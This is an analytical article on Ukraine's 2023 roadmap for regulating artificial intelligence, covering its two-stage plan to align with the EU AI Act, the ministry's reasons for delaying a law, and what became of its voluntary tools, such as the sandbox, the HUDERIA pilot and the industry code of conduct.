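# Ukraine's 2023 roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence

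## What the October 2023 roadmap proposed

The 2023 "Roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence in Ukraine" (*Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні*) is a short set of slides from the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation, known as Mintsyfra. It proposed moving from voluntary guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) to a binding law in two stages. For two to three years, the ministry would offer companies and public bodies tools they could choose to use. Ukraine would then adopt a law that follows the European Union's AI Act.

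Ukraine released the roadmap during the full-scale war that Russia began in February 2022. It had applied to join the EU on 28 February 2022, and according to the European Commission's timeline of the accession process, EU leaders made it a candidate on 23 June 2022. *Key findings of the 2023 Report on Ukraine*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), credits that decision with speeding up reform despite the war. Membership talks had not started when the roadmap came out. The Commission recommended them a month later, EU leaders agreed in December 2023, and they formally opened in June 2024. Candidates must align their laws with the EU's before they join, so Ukraine had reason to care about the EU's AI law even though it was unfinished.

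### The EU law behind the plan

The ministry committed Ukraine to following the EU's AI Act while the text could still change. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, but the European Parliament only settled its position on 14 June 2023, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Position on the AI Act* (2023). Negotiators hoped for a final text by the end of the year but still disagreed over police use of real-time remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. They announced a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023, two months after the roadmap, according to eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*.

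The Act's basic design was already clear, though. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and attaches heavier duties to higher risks. The European Commission describes four levels in the law as it now stands:

- Some practices are illegal because the risk is unacceptable. Social scoring is one, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet is another.
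- High-risk systems include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Before selling one, a provider must assess and reduce its risks, use good data, document how it works and arrange for human oversight.
- A third group carries duties of transparency. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a visible label.
- Everything else, from spam filters to video games, faces no new rules. Most AI systems in the EU belong here.

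The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies build products on. The EU adopted the law in June 2024, according to the European Parliament's *EU AI Act*, and it entered into force that August.

### Who wrote the roadmap

Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister and minister of digital transformation, presented the roadmap, and his deputy Oleksandr Bornyakov explained its voluntary tools. The ministry's announcement, *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), is dated 6 October, but press coverage such as PYMNTS's *Ukraine's AI Regulations Set to Debut in 2024* (2023) gives the release date as Saturday 7 October.

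Accounts of who wrote the roadmap differ slightly. In its announcement, the ministry said that businesspeople, scientists and educators from its expert committee on AI took part in the work, and that the committee prompted a strategy session with Ukrainian AI companies. The ministry's longer consultation document, Rumiantsev's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024), credits the committee with developing the roadmap. OECD's *Roadmap for AI Regulation in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, names the ministry and the committee together.

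The committee became active in July 2023, according to the legal scholar Olena Korvat in *Actual Issues of Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine lists the current members in *AI Committee*, but the membership may have been different in 2023. Oleksii Molchanovskyi of the Ukrainian Catholic University is chairman, and Tymofiy Mylovanov, president of the Kyiv School of Economics, is co-chair and heads the subgroup on regulation. Other members come from law firms, universities, technology companies and digital rights organisations.

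In August 2023 the IT Ukraine Association, the country's main technology industry group, reported in *The ITU joins the workgroup on the regulation of AI issues* (2023) that it had joined the ministry, parliament's digital committee and the national association of lawyers in a working group that aimed to implement the EU's draft Act in Ukraine. But Korvat, citing an interview that Bornyakov gave to Forbes the same month, wrote that the ministry's leaders had no clear conviction that binding requirements were necessary and were content without a national legal framework. If she read the interview correctly, the roadmap was a real shift, since it contained a commitment to a law.

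### Goals and principles

The roadmap has five goals:

1. keep Ukrainian business competitive and give it access to global markets;
2. build Ukraine's brand as a "digital nation" in AI;
3. protect human rights from the risks of developing and using AI systems;
4. create a culture in which companies regulate themselves or share the task with the state;
5. integrate into the European market and adopt EU standards on the way to membership.

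By June 2024 the ministry had cut its list of goals to business competitiveness, human rights and European integration. National branding was no longer a separate goal, and the White Paper kept self-regulation mainly in its discussion of codes of conduct.

The ministry called its method a "bottom-up approach". On the slides, this means moving step by step "from smaller to larger", beginning with measures outside legislation and ending with a law. The phrase alone suggests something wider, that citizens or companies write the rules, and the OECD entry does connect it with broad consultation.

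Five principles accompany the approach. The first, the "service function", means that the state gives companies tools before it gives them obligations. The second is restraint: Ukraine would not try to be among the first to regulate, and would learn from other countries' mistakes. The third is partnership between business and the state. The fourth, a "global perspective", means that drafters would weigh Ukraine's own interests alongside the AI Act's reach over some companies outside the EU and the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to follow EU rules in all their markets because keeping separate standards costs more. The fifth, a "product approach", means giving companies tools that help them enter foreign markets. It overlaps so much with the service function that the White Paper treats the two under one heading.

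Neither the goals nor the principles mention defence. In the ministry's announcement, Fedorov praised military uses of AI such as guiding drones and shooting down missiles, but the slides contain no exemption for them. The ministry explicitly stated an exemption only in the White Paper.

### What stage one would provide

In the first stage, businesses would get tools to prepare for future rules. The state would get time to understand the market and its risks, and to build the capacity to enforce a law, including a regulator. Citizens would get "awareness" of the subject.

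That last item has less substance than the other two. The slides promise that the public will get rules with the world's highest level of protection for human rights, but only "at the final stage". Companies would benefit sooner, from the tools and a clearer idea of the coming rules, and again once Ukraine and the EU had the same legal regime. In *Ukraine develops AI regulation roadmap*, published by the state news agency Ukrinform, Fedorov said that identical rules would ease cooperation with European partners and attract investment. Existing law applied during stage one, and the White Paper later stated that companies still had to obey the law on personal data.

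In an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Fedorov wrote that the first phase would bring "no mandatory requirements or penalties" (*Ukraine's AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*).

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine planned six main tools and charted them over 2023 to 2025. A later English version, on the ministry's *Regulation* page, runs to 2026 and gives a span of years for each step.

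| Tool | Steps in the roadmap | Years in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| White Paper (a full account of the ministry's approach) | Draft; then consultation and publication | 2023–2024; then 2024–2025 |
| Guides | General recommendations; then recommendations for particular sectors | 2023–2024; then 2024–2026 |
| HUDERIA (the Council of Europe's method for assessing an AI system's effect on human rights) | Part in a pilot project; then adaptation for Ukraine | 2023–2024; then 2024–2026 |
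| Regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for testing products against rules) | Preparation; then launch | 2023–2025; then 2025–2026 |
| AI labelling | Use and adaptation | 2023–2026 |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | Encouraging companies to sign | 2023–2026 |

The ministry also sketched a website, the Responsible AI Centre, where people could find all of these. The mock-up has sample guides for medicine and the police, and an invented news item about Ukraine climbing ten places in an international index of responsible AI.

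### When a law would follow

Under the roadmap's bottom-up approach, Ukraine would introduce a law only after companies had the tools to prepare for it and existing ways of protecting citizens' rights and freedoms had proved insufficient. But in setting out the foundations of this approach, the ministry also wrote that Ukraine would "sooner or later" have to implement the AI Act as a condition of European integration.

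These statements are hard to reconcile. Taken literally, the second condition might never be met, because Ukraine could decide that its courts and data protection law were coping well enough without an AI law. But Ukraine needs an AI law to join the EU, so as long as it wants to join, the condition could at most affect when the law is passed. Even then, it is hard to see how the condition would work, because the slides include no test of sufficiency and assign nobody to apply one. The ministry expected stage two to begin when the EU asked for implementation, which has little to do with how well Ukrainian law protects people.

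The condition about tools has more substance, because anyone can check whether a sandbox or a set of guides exists, and it makes sense to delay companies' duties until they have had help preparing. The most workable reading is probably that the goal of EU membership settled whether there would be a law, while the readiness of companies and the state would influence how soon it came.

The other condition, which tests whether existing protection is enough, may be left over from an earlier debate. According to the White Paper, the discussions behind Ukraine's approach had covered the option of relying on existing legislation without a special AI law, and such a test would fit that option. By June 2024 the ministry no longer left the matter open. It described binding regulation as necessary and denied that recommendations could ever replace it. It also reported that EU officials had told Ukraine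 at a meeting in April 2024 not to wait for accession, when the Act would apply directly. They wanted Ukraine to write the Act's content into national law beforehand and have a supervisory body in place by the time it joined.

### Stage two and its percentages

Drafting of the law was to start in 2024, after the EU had adopted its AI Act and while companies were still in the voluntary period. The drafters were supposed to use what the state learned from that period to keep the burden on business reasonable.

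The ministry ruled out developing standards that contradicted the AI Act, replacing the Act's requirements with ones from other countries' laws and policies, or mixing the two. According to the White Paper, a mixture could complicate full implementation of the EU rules later. The roadmap does allow Ukraine to adopt the rules in phases, introducing the most demanding provisions gradually.

One slide gives a "possible timeline" for this, with the EU's AI Act in 2024 and Ukrainian drafts in 2024, 2026 and 2027. It also lists 20%, 50% and 100%, which seem to be the shares of the AI Act that the three successive drafts would contain. The White Paper repeats only the 20% and 50%, and neither document defines what the percentages measure.

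A company's planning would depend a good deal on what the figures measure. If they refer to the share of articles, a 20% draft could consist largely of definitions, bans and provisions setting up a regulator, and most businesses would notice little. If they refer to the share of obligations, the same draft could affect far more businesses. The figures could also refer to the share of provisions in force at a given date, though the word "draft" on the slide makes this less likely.

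Legal duties would not take effect in any of these years. Officials were only to start drafting the law in 2024, although PYMNTS reported that Ukraine would unveil AI regulations that year. Parliament would then have to pass the draft. The White Paper also raises the possibility that the law could delay some provisions, mainly those that impose obligations and cover the great majority of AI systems. The EU's AI law shows how long the process can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the first bans applied from February 2025, and the Commission now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for rules on high-risk uses in areas such as employment and education.

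The start of drafting was also delayed. The roadmap scheduled preparation of the law to begin in 2024, but dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law* reports that, at its first meeting, the ministry's working group on legal regulation of AI discussed creating the law during 2026.

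## Why the ministry delayed a law, and how others responded

The ministry's slides give reasons for waiting that would also apply in peacetime: companies need time to prepare, the state needs to understand the market, and Ukraine can learn from other countries' mistakes. The slides do not mention the war. Fedorov did mention it when he presented the roadmap, but not as a reason for delay. In the ministry's announcement, he listed military uses of AI and said that work on a regulatory framework would help Ukraine "move faster in this direction". In his article for the Atlantic Council, he defended a soft approach on the grounds that rapid regulation is "always risky" in fast-moving fields. The ministry set out its wartime reasons for delay eight months after the roadmap, in Rumiantsev's White Paper.

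### Learning from others' mistakes

The ministry's first argument for delay was that AI is new. The White Paper pointed out that lawmakers who wrote earlier digital laws could use experience from before the internet. E-commerce law extends old principles of trade, and data protection law was updated repeatedly as record-keeping moved from paper to computers. AI in its present form had no offline predecessor, so the ministry thought Ukraine was "starting almost from scratch" and would be unwise to regulate among the first. In the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024), Bornyakov warned that "any drastic moves" might slow the sector down.

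This is a good reason not to write a law from scratch, but a weaker reason to delay copying one. The ministry had already ruled out requirements that contradict the AI Act, so Ukraine would have to adopt most of the text even if it saw mistakes in it. The ministry partly acknowledged this in the White Paper. It expected that even if the state could not change the EU's provisions, practical experience would help it adapt how it applied them, for example by publishing explanations, or add provisions where the law had gaps.

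So the useful lessons would mostly be about enforcement, and the timing was poor for learning them. A preparatory stage lasting two to three years from October 2023 would end by October 2026, but the EU's duties for high-risk uses in areas such as employment start only in December 2027. The ministry could not have known that the EU would postpone these duties, but even the original date of August 2026 would have left Ukraine with almost no enforcement to study.

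### The cost of a regulator

The argument about enforcement capacity is stronger. The ministry reasoned that harmful uses of AI can repeat quickly and lawsuits take too long, so a ban does little without an authority that can order a company to stop. The White Paper compares this with online child sexual abuse material, where the child suffers again each time someone views the material and a removal system that waits for a court decision does not work.

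Such an authority needs money, specialists and a separate law defining its powers. The ministry judged it "extremely unlikely" that Ukraine could find enough money and people in wartime. It concluded that it was "virtually impossible" to adopt the EU rules, and set up a regulator for them, as soon as the EU had passed them.

The only sum in the ministry's argument is the £10 million that the UK government intended to spend on strengthening its existing regulators' ability to deal with AI. The ministry wrote that Ukraine could not afford a comparable amount, or even a proportionate one. The figure gives a sense of scale, but the White Paper does not estimate what a Ukrainian regulator would cost. Britain was also adding to the budgets of bodies it already had, while the ministry assumed that Ukraine needed a new one. The ministry did not discuss the possibly cheaper option of giving a few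 early duties to an existing office, such as the Ombudsman's, which had worked with it on AI and personal data.

The argument also does not justify a delay of two to three years in particular. If Ukraine could not afford a regulator in 2024 because of the war, it presumably could not afford one for as long as the war continued. The ministry planned to have officials build expertise by assessing real products during stage one, but this would not help with the budget. The ministry did not say what would happen if the war outlasted the preparatory stage.

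### Companies and the Brussels effect

The ministry's market argument is mainly about why the eventual law should copy the EU's, and it supports delay only indirectly. If Ukrainian AI companies already had to meet EU rules to sell abroad, they needed help with compliance sooner than they needed a national law.

The ministry cited a study of Ukraine's AI sector in which 94 companies (43%) had headquarters in Ukraine and 125 (57%) had them abroad. It took this as a sign that Ukrainian business focused mainly on international markets. A third, overlapping group of 34 companies (15%), which included outsourcing firms, worked on joint AI products or on components for other companies' products. According to the White Paper, EU companies would find it hard to work with Ukrainian partners who ignored the AI Act, because European regulators could penalise the joint product.

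The ministry expected the Brussels effect to extend the EU's influence further, so it saw little point in a distinctive Ukrainian standard. It argued that Britain and Japan could take their own approaches because they had large domestic markets and no commitments to join the EU.

But a company's headquarters do not reliably indicate where it sells. A startup may register in the United States to please investors but have its customers elsewhere, and a company based in Kyiv may export everything it makes. The figures also group all foreign headquarters together as "abroad," so they do not show how many are in the EU.

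The study has other weaknesses. The consulting company Saturday Team carried it out for AI HOUSE, an association of AI specialists, and the investment group Roosh, with the ministry's support. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Ukraine ranks second in the number of AI companies* (2024), the study drew on international and Ukrainian rankings and the views of 350 specialists and 42 people from education, business and investment. It counted 243 AI companies at the end of 2023, 24 more than the headquarters figures cover.

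The definition of an AI company is also unclear. The Kyiv Post noted that the study's examples included Monobank, a digital bank, and Ajax Systems, which makes security equipment. It questioned whether a business that adds another company's AI service to its product belongs on the list. It also found that the study listed the value of Preply, an online education platform, as $440.8 billion instead of $440.8 million. In his Atlantic Council article, Fedorov had mentioned just over 60 registered AI companies, though he said the list was far from exhaustive.

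Trade figures are better evidence of where Ukrainian companies sell, although they cover all IT services, not just AI. The United States bought 37.2% of Ukraine's IT exports in 2024 and the United Kingdom 8.8%, according to National Bank data in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's IT exports in 2024 decrease by 4.2%*. EU countries together accounted for 35.8%, almost the same as the year before, dev.ua reported. That share may overstate sales to European users. Malta and Cyprus each bought more than Germany, probably because clients register their companies there.

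The ministry was right that the industry seeks customers abroad. More than 91% of the IT companies surveyed for IT Ukraine Association's *Digital Tiger* planned to promote their products or services in key partner countries. European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026) reported that a significant share of the AI sector exports or plans to. The idea that EU rules would bind most of these companies anyway has less support. A Ukrainian firm that writes software for a hospital in Texas has no reason to follow the AI Act unless its client also does business in Europe. The Brussels effect would not apply to a Ukrainian company that sells only to Ukrainian banks or city councils.

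The ministry may also have overestimated the burden of an early law. The study found that Ukraine's AI startups were unusually concentrated in marketing, gaming and business software. Many such products would be subject to few duties under the AI Act, although software for screening job applicants would be subject to many. Fedorov later made a different argument for restraint. In his Atlantic Council article he had called Ukraine one of the world's leading AI innovators, but in June 2025 he said it lacked a developed AI market that needed strict regulation, according to NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025).

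### Keeping defence out

The war was one reason the ministry wanted to give civilian companies time and keep their burdens light before a law arrived. It was also a reason to leave military AI without any national regulation, and the ministry set no date for changing that.

Fedorov made the civilian case in his foreword to the White Paper, writing that Ukraine's development required "maximum deregulation" and less bureaucracy. There is some evidence that the sector was under strain. Specialists consulted for the AI HOUSE study named financial constraints and the loss of talent because of the invasion among their main challenges. These problems are good reasons to keep compliance costs low, but they do not show how long a law should be delayed.

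The ministry argued for excluding defence because a national law restricting military AI would put Ukraine at a disadvantage against Russia, which would not restrict itself. It saw international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war, as the only workable route to responsible military AI. States could write a new convention or update existing ones, provided that they also created an effective way to check compliance. Otherwise, Russia could sign a treaty and ignore it, leaving Ukraine with the same disadvantage as a national law would.

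The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Deciding which systems count as defence is difficult because the White Paper refers to the "defence sector" without defining it, and a company may sell the same image recognition software to an army unit and a police force.

Vitaliy Goncharuk, who headed an earlier Ukrainian expert committee on AI from 2020 to 2022, wrote in Futurium's *The War in Ukraine and AI Regulation* that activists and private companies had done most of the work on military AI since the invasion. Many systems did not follow privacy requirements because the goal was survival. He thought Ukraine might have done worse on the battlefield if their makers had strictly followed the law.

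Goncharuk drew a different lesson from this than the ministry did. His committee had cut much of the defence material from Ukraine's 2020 AI policy to avoid public objections, and he later regretted this. He wanted such documents to contain separate plans for peacetime and wartime, including rules on what happens after a war to personal data collected during it. He also warned small and medium-sized countries against blindly copying the laws of large ones. He was not commenting on the roadmap, but his proposal addresses what happens to wartime systems when they return to civilian use, which the ministry's exemption leaves open.

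It is unclear how much the exemption covered in practice. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, published in November 2024 by the Washington think tank CSIS, described military AI as still experimental and overwhelmingly in supporting roles. However, the Kyiv Post noted reports since at least 2023 of Ukrainian drones that could identify targets on their own.

### The April 2024 meeting with the EU

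Two months before the White Paper came out, EU officials met with Ukraine and Moldova, both candidates for membership, to explain how they should adopt EU law, particularly on digital matters. The ministry's account of the meeting is the main evidence for what the EU wanted at this stage.

The EU side insisted that Ukraine transpose the AI Act (write its content into national law) and set up a supervisory body before accession. It stressed that this body should build up skills and experience.

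According to the ministry, the EU side also said that relying on the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI was not an adequate alternative to transposing the AI Act. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had been preparing the convention with Ukraine's participation. As a treaty of general principles, the convention would have been much easier to adopt than the Act.

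The EU was more flexible about timing. It set no requirements for when provisions identical to the Act's should take effect, and the ministry concluded that it could introduce them in stages. The meeting thus left room for delay, but it made indefinite delay harder to justify by a lack of money, because Ukraine would have to pay for a regulator before it joined, whether or not the war had ended.

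### Protection before a law

In the White Paper, the ministry raised the objection that voluntary rules would leave citizens unprotected until binding ones arrive. It acknowledged that nobody has to follow recommendations and wrote that "we do not currently have a better tool".

One of the ministry's two replies was that existing law still applied, above all the law on personal data, which gives people a right to protection from automated decisions with legal consequences for them. Experts from an EU-funded project wrote guidance on this with the Ombudsman's Office and the ministry, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Artificial intelligence and human rights*. The guidance, EU4DigitalUA's *Human rights in the era of artificial intelligence* (2024), draws on Ukrainian and international law and on the practice of foreign regulators such as Spain's data protection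 agency.

The ministry also replied that early penalties would not work. The state could not track every company that broke the rules, so it "would simply not be physically able" to fine them all or ban their products. The ministry expected people to benefit more from companies that had learned to build safer products than from penalties officials could not impose.

These replies are in tension. When the ministry explained the need for a regulator, it argued that a ban and a right to sue are not enough to stop harmful AI. If that is right, data protection law has the same weakness wherever people must enforce it through the courts. It also leaves gaps; for example, it does not generally require a provider to test a high-risk system before selling it or to label a deepfake.

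The point about penalties is plausible for a full copy of the AI Act, which would require officials to check many products, but less convincing for a short list of bans. A ban can deter some offenders even if the state does not catch them all, and the EU brought in its prohibitions well before its other main duties. The ministry could have proposed similar bans for stage one and did not explain why it preferred no new obligations.

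### Reactions in 2023 and 2024

In a Kantar Ukraine survey that the ministry cited in the White Paper, 45% of respondents thought Ukraine needed a law on AI, 14% opposed one and 41% were undecided. Support was higher among people with above-average finances (53%) and those with higher education (51%). This is clear evidence against ruling out a law, but the question was not about timing, and supporters could have been content to wait three years.

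Only 19.6% of respondents said they could recognise text written by ChatGPT or a similar program, while 34.1% said they trusted such text. The ministry took these answers as a sign of a significant risk of manipulation. The White Paper does not specify the sample for the question about a law, and some of Kantar's other 2023 surveys on AI covered only people aged 18 to 55 in cities of at least 50,000, outside occupied territories and war zones. It would therefore be risky to treat the 45% as a national figure.

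Early press coverage added little to the ministry's announcement. ForkLog's *Ukraine unveils roadmap for AI regulation* repeated it and quoted only Fedorov and Bornyakov. Ukrinform also focused its report on Fedorov's statements.

Few named supporters or critics are on record from these two years. The main source on business opinion is the ministry, which reported after its consultations that only "a certain share" of companies was sceptical of the EU's AI Act and that most understood why Ukraine would adopt it. It gave no numbers and did not name the sceptics, and the companies that understood the reason for the law did not necessarily support it. Mezha's *Ethical implementation of AI* reported that fourteen IT companies later formed a self-regulatory organisation, which suggests that at least some were willing to go along with the voluntary stage.

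Mykhailo Kryachko, chairman of parliament's digital committee, had expressed mixed feelings even before the roadmap. The Ukrainian National Bar Association's *How will the EU regulate artificial intelligence (AI)* quotes him in August 2023 as saying that Ukraine would have to implement the AI Act. But he also wanted to study Asian countries that, to attract investment, had regulated only partly or not at all, and Canada, where he saw an emphasis on encouraging AI.

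Lawyers mostly described the plan without taking sides. Stefanovych and Kharytonov (2024) summarised it neutrally for the European Business Association in *Ukraine Takes Steps Towards AI Regulation*. They predicted that future rules would probably concern the armed forces, police and healthcare, but two months later the ministry ruled out national regulation of defence. According to the Ukrainian National Bar Association, Serhii Barbashyn, who chairs its committee for young lawyers, presented Ukraine's work on AI regulation at a conference in London that September.

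Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026), in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, called the approach pragmatic given the constraints on Ukraine and the uncertainty around the AI Act. The entrepreneur Artem Borodatyuk wanted Ukraine to wait much longer, at least ten years, before any strict regulation, according to dev.ua's *Borodatyuk called on the Ukrainian authorities to postpone strict regulation of AI*.

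Two digital-rights organisations, Digital Security Lab and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), agreed in principle to help during the voluntary period. Under a scheme in the White Paper, they would review users' complaints about AI platforms and pass well-founded ones to the companies for priority treatment. The ministry estimated that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google could cover about 84% of possible human rights violations. But 84% was those companies' combined share of the market for generative AI models and platforms, which does not measure how often AI violates people's rights. A face recognition system or a bank's credit model may not involve any of these companies. Agreeing to handle complaints also does not necessarily mean that the two organisations supported delaying a law.

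The ministry gave everyone three months from publication to comment on the White Paper, by email or through an online form, and reserved the right to extend the period. It planned to then revise the text into a final version that both the state and business could accept as a guide. However, it had made the basic choice to begin without binding rules eight months before the consultation opened.

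## The voluntary tools and what became of them

The ministry's case for delay depended on what companies and officials would do with the extra time. In Rumiantsev's White Paper, the ministry described the voluntary tools in much more detail than on the slides, explained how a company would move from one to the next, and added a tool that the roadmap lacked, a platform for legal advice.

### How the tools were meant to fit together

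A company would start with an impact assessment, a questionnaire for rating a product's effect on human rights as low, medium or high. The ministry expected this to be harder than assessing how a product handles personal data, and promised state help. It planned to adapt the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method rather than write its own.

The rating would affect what help the company got next. In the regulatory sandbox, experts would check a product against all the requirements of the future law. The state could only handle a limited number of products, so those with a medium or high rating would have priority. Social significance would also count, and startups and smaller firms would get some preference. Companies that did not get a place in the sandbox could use the legal advice platform, which would give them recommendations suited to their rating. Their own lawyers, or law firms working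 for free, would help them follow these recommendations.

Labelling does not depend on the rating. A developer fills in a web form about the system's training data, its algorithms and its "decision space", meaning the range of outputs it can produce. The form generates a label for the developer's website. The ministry compared this to the list of ingredients on food, although a developer, unlike a food producer, would decide how much to disclose. The ministry also said that the label is not a certification.

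Recommendations would give general or sector-specific advice, and codes of conduct would turn some of that advice into public promises by companies. The ministry expected companies to keep these promises to protect their reputations. That only works if somebody notices when a company breaks its promise, so the ministry asked readers to suggest ways to monitor companies, such as voluntary reports or quarterly meetings.

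### A hypothetical hiring tool

Suppose a small company in Lviv sells software that scores job applications, and a German retailer wants to buy it. The EU's AI Act treats such software as high-risk.

The company begins with the impact assessment and probably gets a high rating, since the White Paper cites automated hiring as a decision in which bias can do serious harm. It now knows it has a problem to manage but does not yet have a list of its duties under the AI Act.

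The high rating helps the company get into the sandbox. There, experts find that the software was trained on an earlier client's hiring decisions and gives lower scores to people with career breaks, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. They recommend retraining the model, testing it again and letting a recruiter overrule the score. If the sandbox had been full, the company would have received legal advice instead, possibly without anyone testing the model.

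Next, the company fills in the labelling form. It could truthfully describe its training data as "past hiring decisions" without mentioning the problem with career breaks. Finally, it signs a code of conduct and promises to avoid discrimination.

The company has gained a free audit, a better product, some of the documents it will need under the AI Act and something to show the retailer. It has not proved that the software complies with the Act, because Ukrainian experts cannot decide that for a European regulator. It also has not proved that the retrained model is fair to applicants in Germany, whose CVs may differ from those in the tests, or that the next version will be fair.

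### What the ministry delivered

The planned dates below come from the White Paper and the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's later version of the roadmap.

| Tool | Planned | Delivered by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White Paper | Draft in 2023–2024, publication after consultation in 2024–2025 | Consultation version in June 2024 |
| HUDERIA | Pilot in 2023–2024, adaptation in 2024–2026 | Pilot in 2024–2025, adaptation under way |
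| Sandbox | Launch in 2025–2026 | Launch in June 2025 |
| Code of conduct | Promotion in 2023–2026 | Code in December 2024, organisation to monitor it in June 2025 |
| Recommendations | General in 2023–2024, sectoral in 2024–2026 | Ten sectoral guides |
| Labelling | Use and adaptation in 2023–2026 | No launch on record |
| Legal advice platform | No date | No launch on record |
| Responsible AI Centre | No date | A website with some of the planned functions |

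The ministry kept to its schedule fairly well for a government at war, but it is much harder to tell whether the tools changed any products.

### The sandbox

The government approved the sandbox in autumn 2024 (Komersant Ukrainian, *The government has given the go-ahead to launch Sandbox*, 2024). The ministry opened it in June 2025 with the Ukrainian Startup Fund, also known as the Innovation Development Fund, and announced it in *Free audit and consultations for innovative startups* (2025). In *One year after the adoption of the Sandbox resolution* (2025), the ministry said it had needed the intervening months to design the project, set up online accounts and recruit experts. The team had 25 people, including 11 lawyers and six specialists in AI and blockchain. They audit a product's legal position, technology and business model for free.

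Artellence was the first company to finish testing, in October 2025. The company analyses large amounts of openly available data and has built its own facial recognition system, according to the ministry's *The first company successfully completed testing within the Sandbox* (2025). By mid-November, more than 30 companies or teams had applied to the sandbox and two companies had finished. The government then opened it to sole proprietors and added energy and culture to its fields, as the ministry reported in *Sandbox is becoming more accessible for developers and startups* (2025). By June 2026 the sandbox had received more than 80 applications, and all 15 companies in the first cohort had completed testing, according to the ministry's *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox* (2026).

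These figures show real demand, but there is less evidence of effect. The ministry wrote that companies had turned the experts' advice into "concrete improvements" in their products and business processes, but it gave no examples and did not report how many faults the experts found or how many participants later sold in the EU. It also called a positive assessment a "green light for investors" without naming an investor who had relied on one.

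The sandbox was also supposed to give officials practice for a future regulator. But the ministry recruited its experts from the private sector, and they sign confidentiality agreements, so most of the people who have practised auditing AI products will not work for the regulator unless it hires them. Officials may still learn a good deal, because participants can get feedback from the government bodies responsible for their sector, and the team is due to give the Cabinet a report with proposals for legislation by the end of 2026.

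### HUDERIA

The HUDERIA pilot began in September 2024 with training run by the ministry and the law firm Juscutum. American and British aid paid for it, according to Juscutum's *Responsible AI* (2024). Each company had a mentor with legal expertise and worked through the method's four parts: analysing the risks of the setting where people would use the product, consulting those it might affect, assessing the impact on them and planning how to reduce any harm. The method also calls for repeating the assessment as the product or its use changes.

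According to Leslie and Klymchuk's *From Treaty to Practice*, the products included a career planning tool, a fitness app that uses computer vision, software that fills in doctors' reports and a video analytics platform. Participants asked for basic training in human rights and for more examples of how severe a given harm would be for different groups. They also wanted a separate tool or guidance for checking compliance with the AI Act. This last request shows a gap in the original plan, because a company can complete a human rights assessment and still not know what EU law requires of it.

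Leslie and Klymchuk concluded that the pilot confirmed the method was useful for improving products. They are not neutral judges, since Klymchuk advises the ministry and Leslie is a professor at Queen Mary University of London, which helped develop HUDERIA. They describe what participants thought of the process but do not identify any product that changed as a result.

The White Paper proposed that companies enter the sandbox through the HUDERIA assessment. Instead, the ministry added HUDERIA to the sandbox's services in August 2025, two months after the sandbox opened, as one of several audits available to companies already admitted. The ministry therefore could not have used it to select the earliest participants.

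The Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* describes a separate project to adapt the method for Ukraine, which will create simpler assessment tools, document templates and a prototype that uses AI to help with evaluation. These would matter to the many companies that will never have a mentor.

### The code of conduct

Companies drafted the code quickly. In a declaration dated 24 September and published by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine (2024), they gave themselves three months to finish it, and the final text is dated 16 December. The ministry, its expert committee and the digital rights organisation CEDEM initiated the work.

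The *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2024) from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has 14 signatories: Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe, Preply, Uklon, LUN, YouScan, LetsData, Valtech, WINSTARS.AI, DroneUA, Gametree.me, EVE.calls and BlueBird. Several are among the country's best-known technology companies, but 14 is about 6% of the 243 AI companies that the AI HOUSE study counted at the end of 2023.

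The code has eight principles, covering risk management, safety, privacy, fairness, transparency, human oversight, public awareness and intellectual property. It does not apply to defence or national security. Each principle has a list of measures that a company "may" take, such as checking training data for bias, telling users that they are talking to a machine, or even refraining from social scoring.

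In the initial phase, a company complies if it puts at least one example of the principles into practice and describes it in a report. The hypothetical company from Lviv could meet this standard by training its staff, without testing whether its software treats mothers fairly. The low threshold may have helped attract signatories, but it means compliance reveals very little about a product.

The companies also promised to help create a self-regulatory organisation within six months. They founded it on 30 June 2025, two weeks late, with a memorandum published by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine (2025). The 14 founders are the same companies, except that Yieldy, a software company, replaced BlueBird. CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association provide the secretariat.

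The memorandum is stricter than the code. Signatories must check their own compliance regularly and report by 31 January each year on what they did and any violations they found. The secretariat reviews the reports and can issue warnings or demand corrections, and the members can expel a company by a simple majority. Companies therefore judge one another, which could make them protective of the code's reputation or reluctant to embarrass a business partner.

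The first reports under this timetable were due in January 2026, but no signatory appears to have published one. The code only requires companies to share their reports with each other. They also promise to publish something about their work each year, but a blog post is enough. This weakens the ministry's theory of how codes work, because customers cannot punish a company for failures they don't hear about.

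### Recommendations

The Ministry of Digital Transformation and its partners produced more guidance than anything else. The first sector-specific guidance, for the media, was ready before the White Paper. Slides in the Ukrainian Bar Association's *UkrAIne* also list guidance covering human rights, advertising, schools, intellectual property and public servants, with guides for developers, universities and lawyers still in progress. The developers' guide followed in June 2025, with chapters from the ministry on assessing human rights effects and preventing discrimination.

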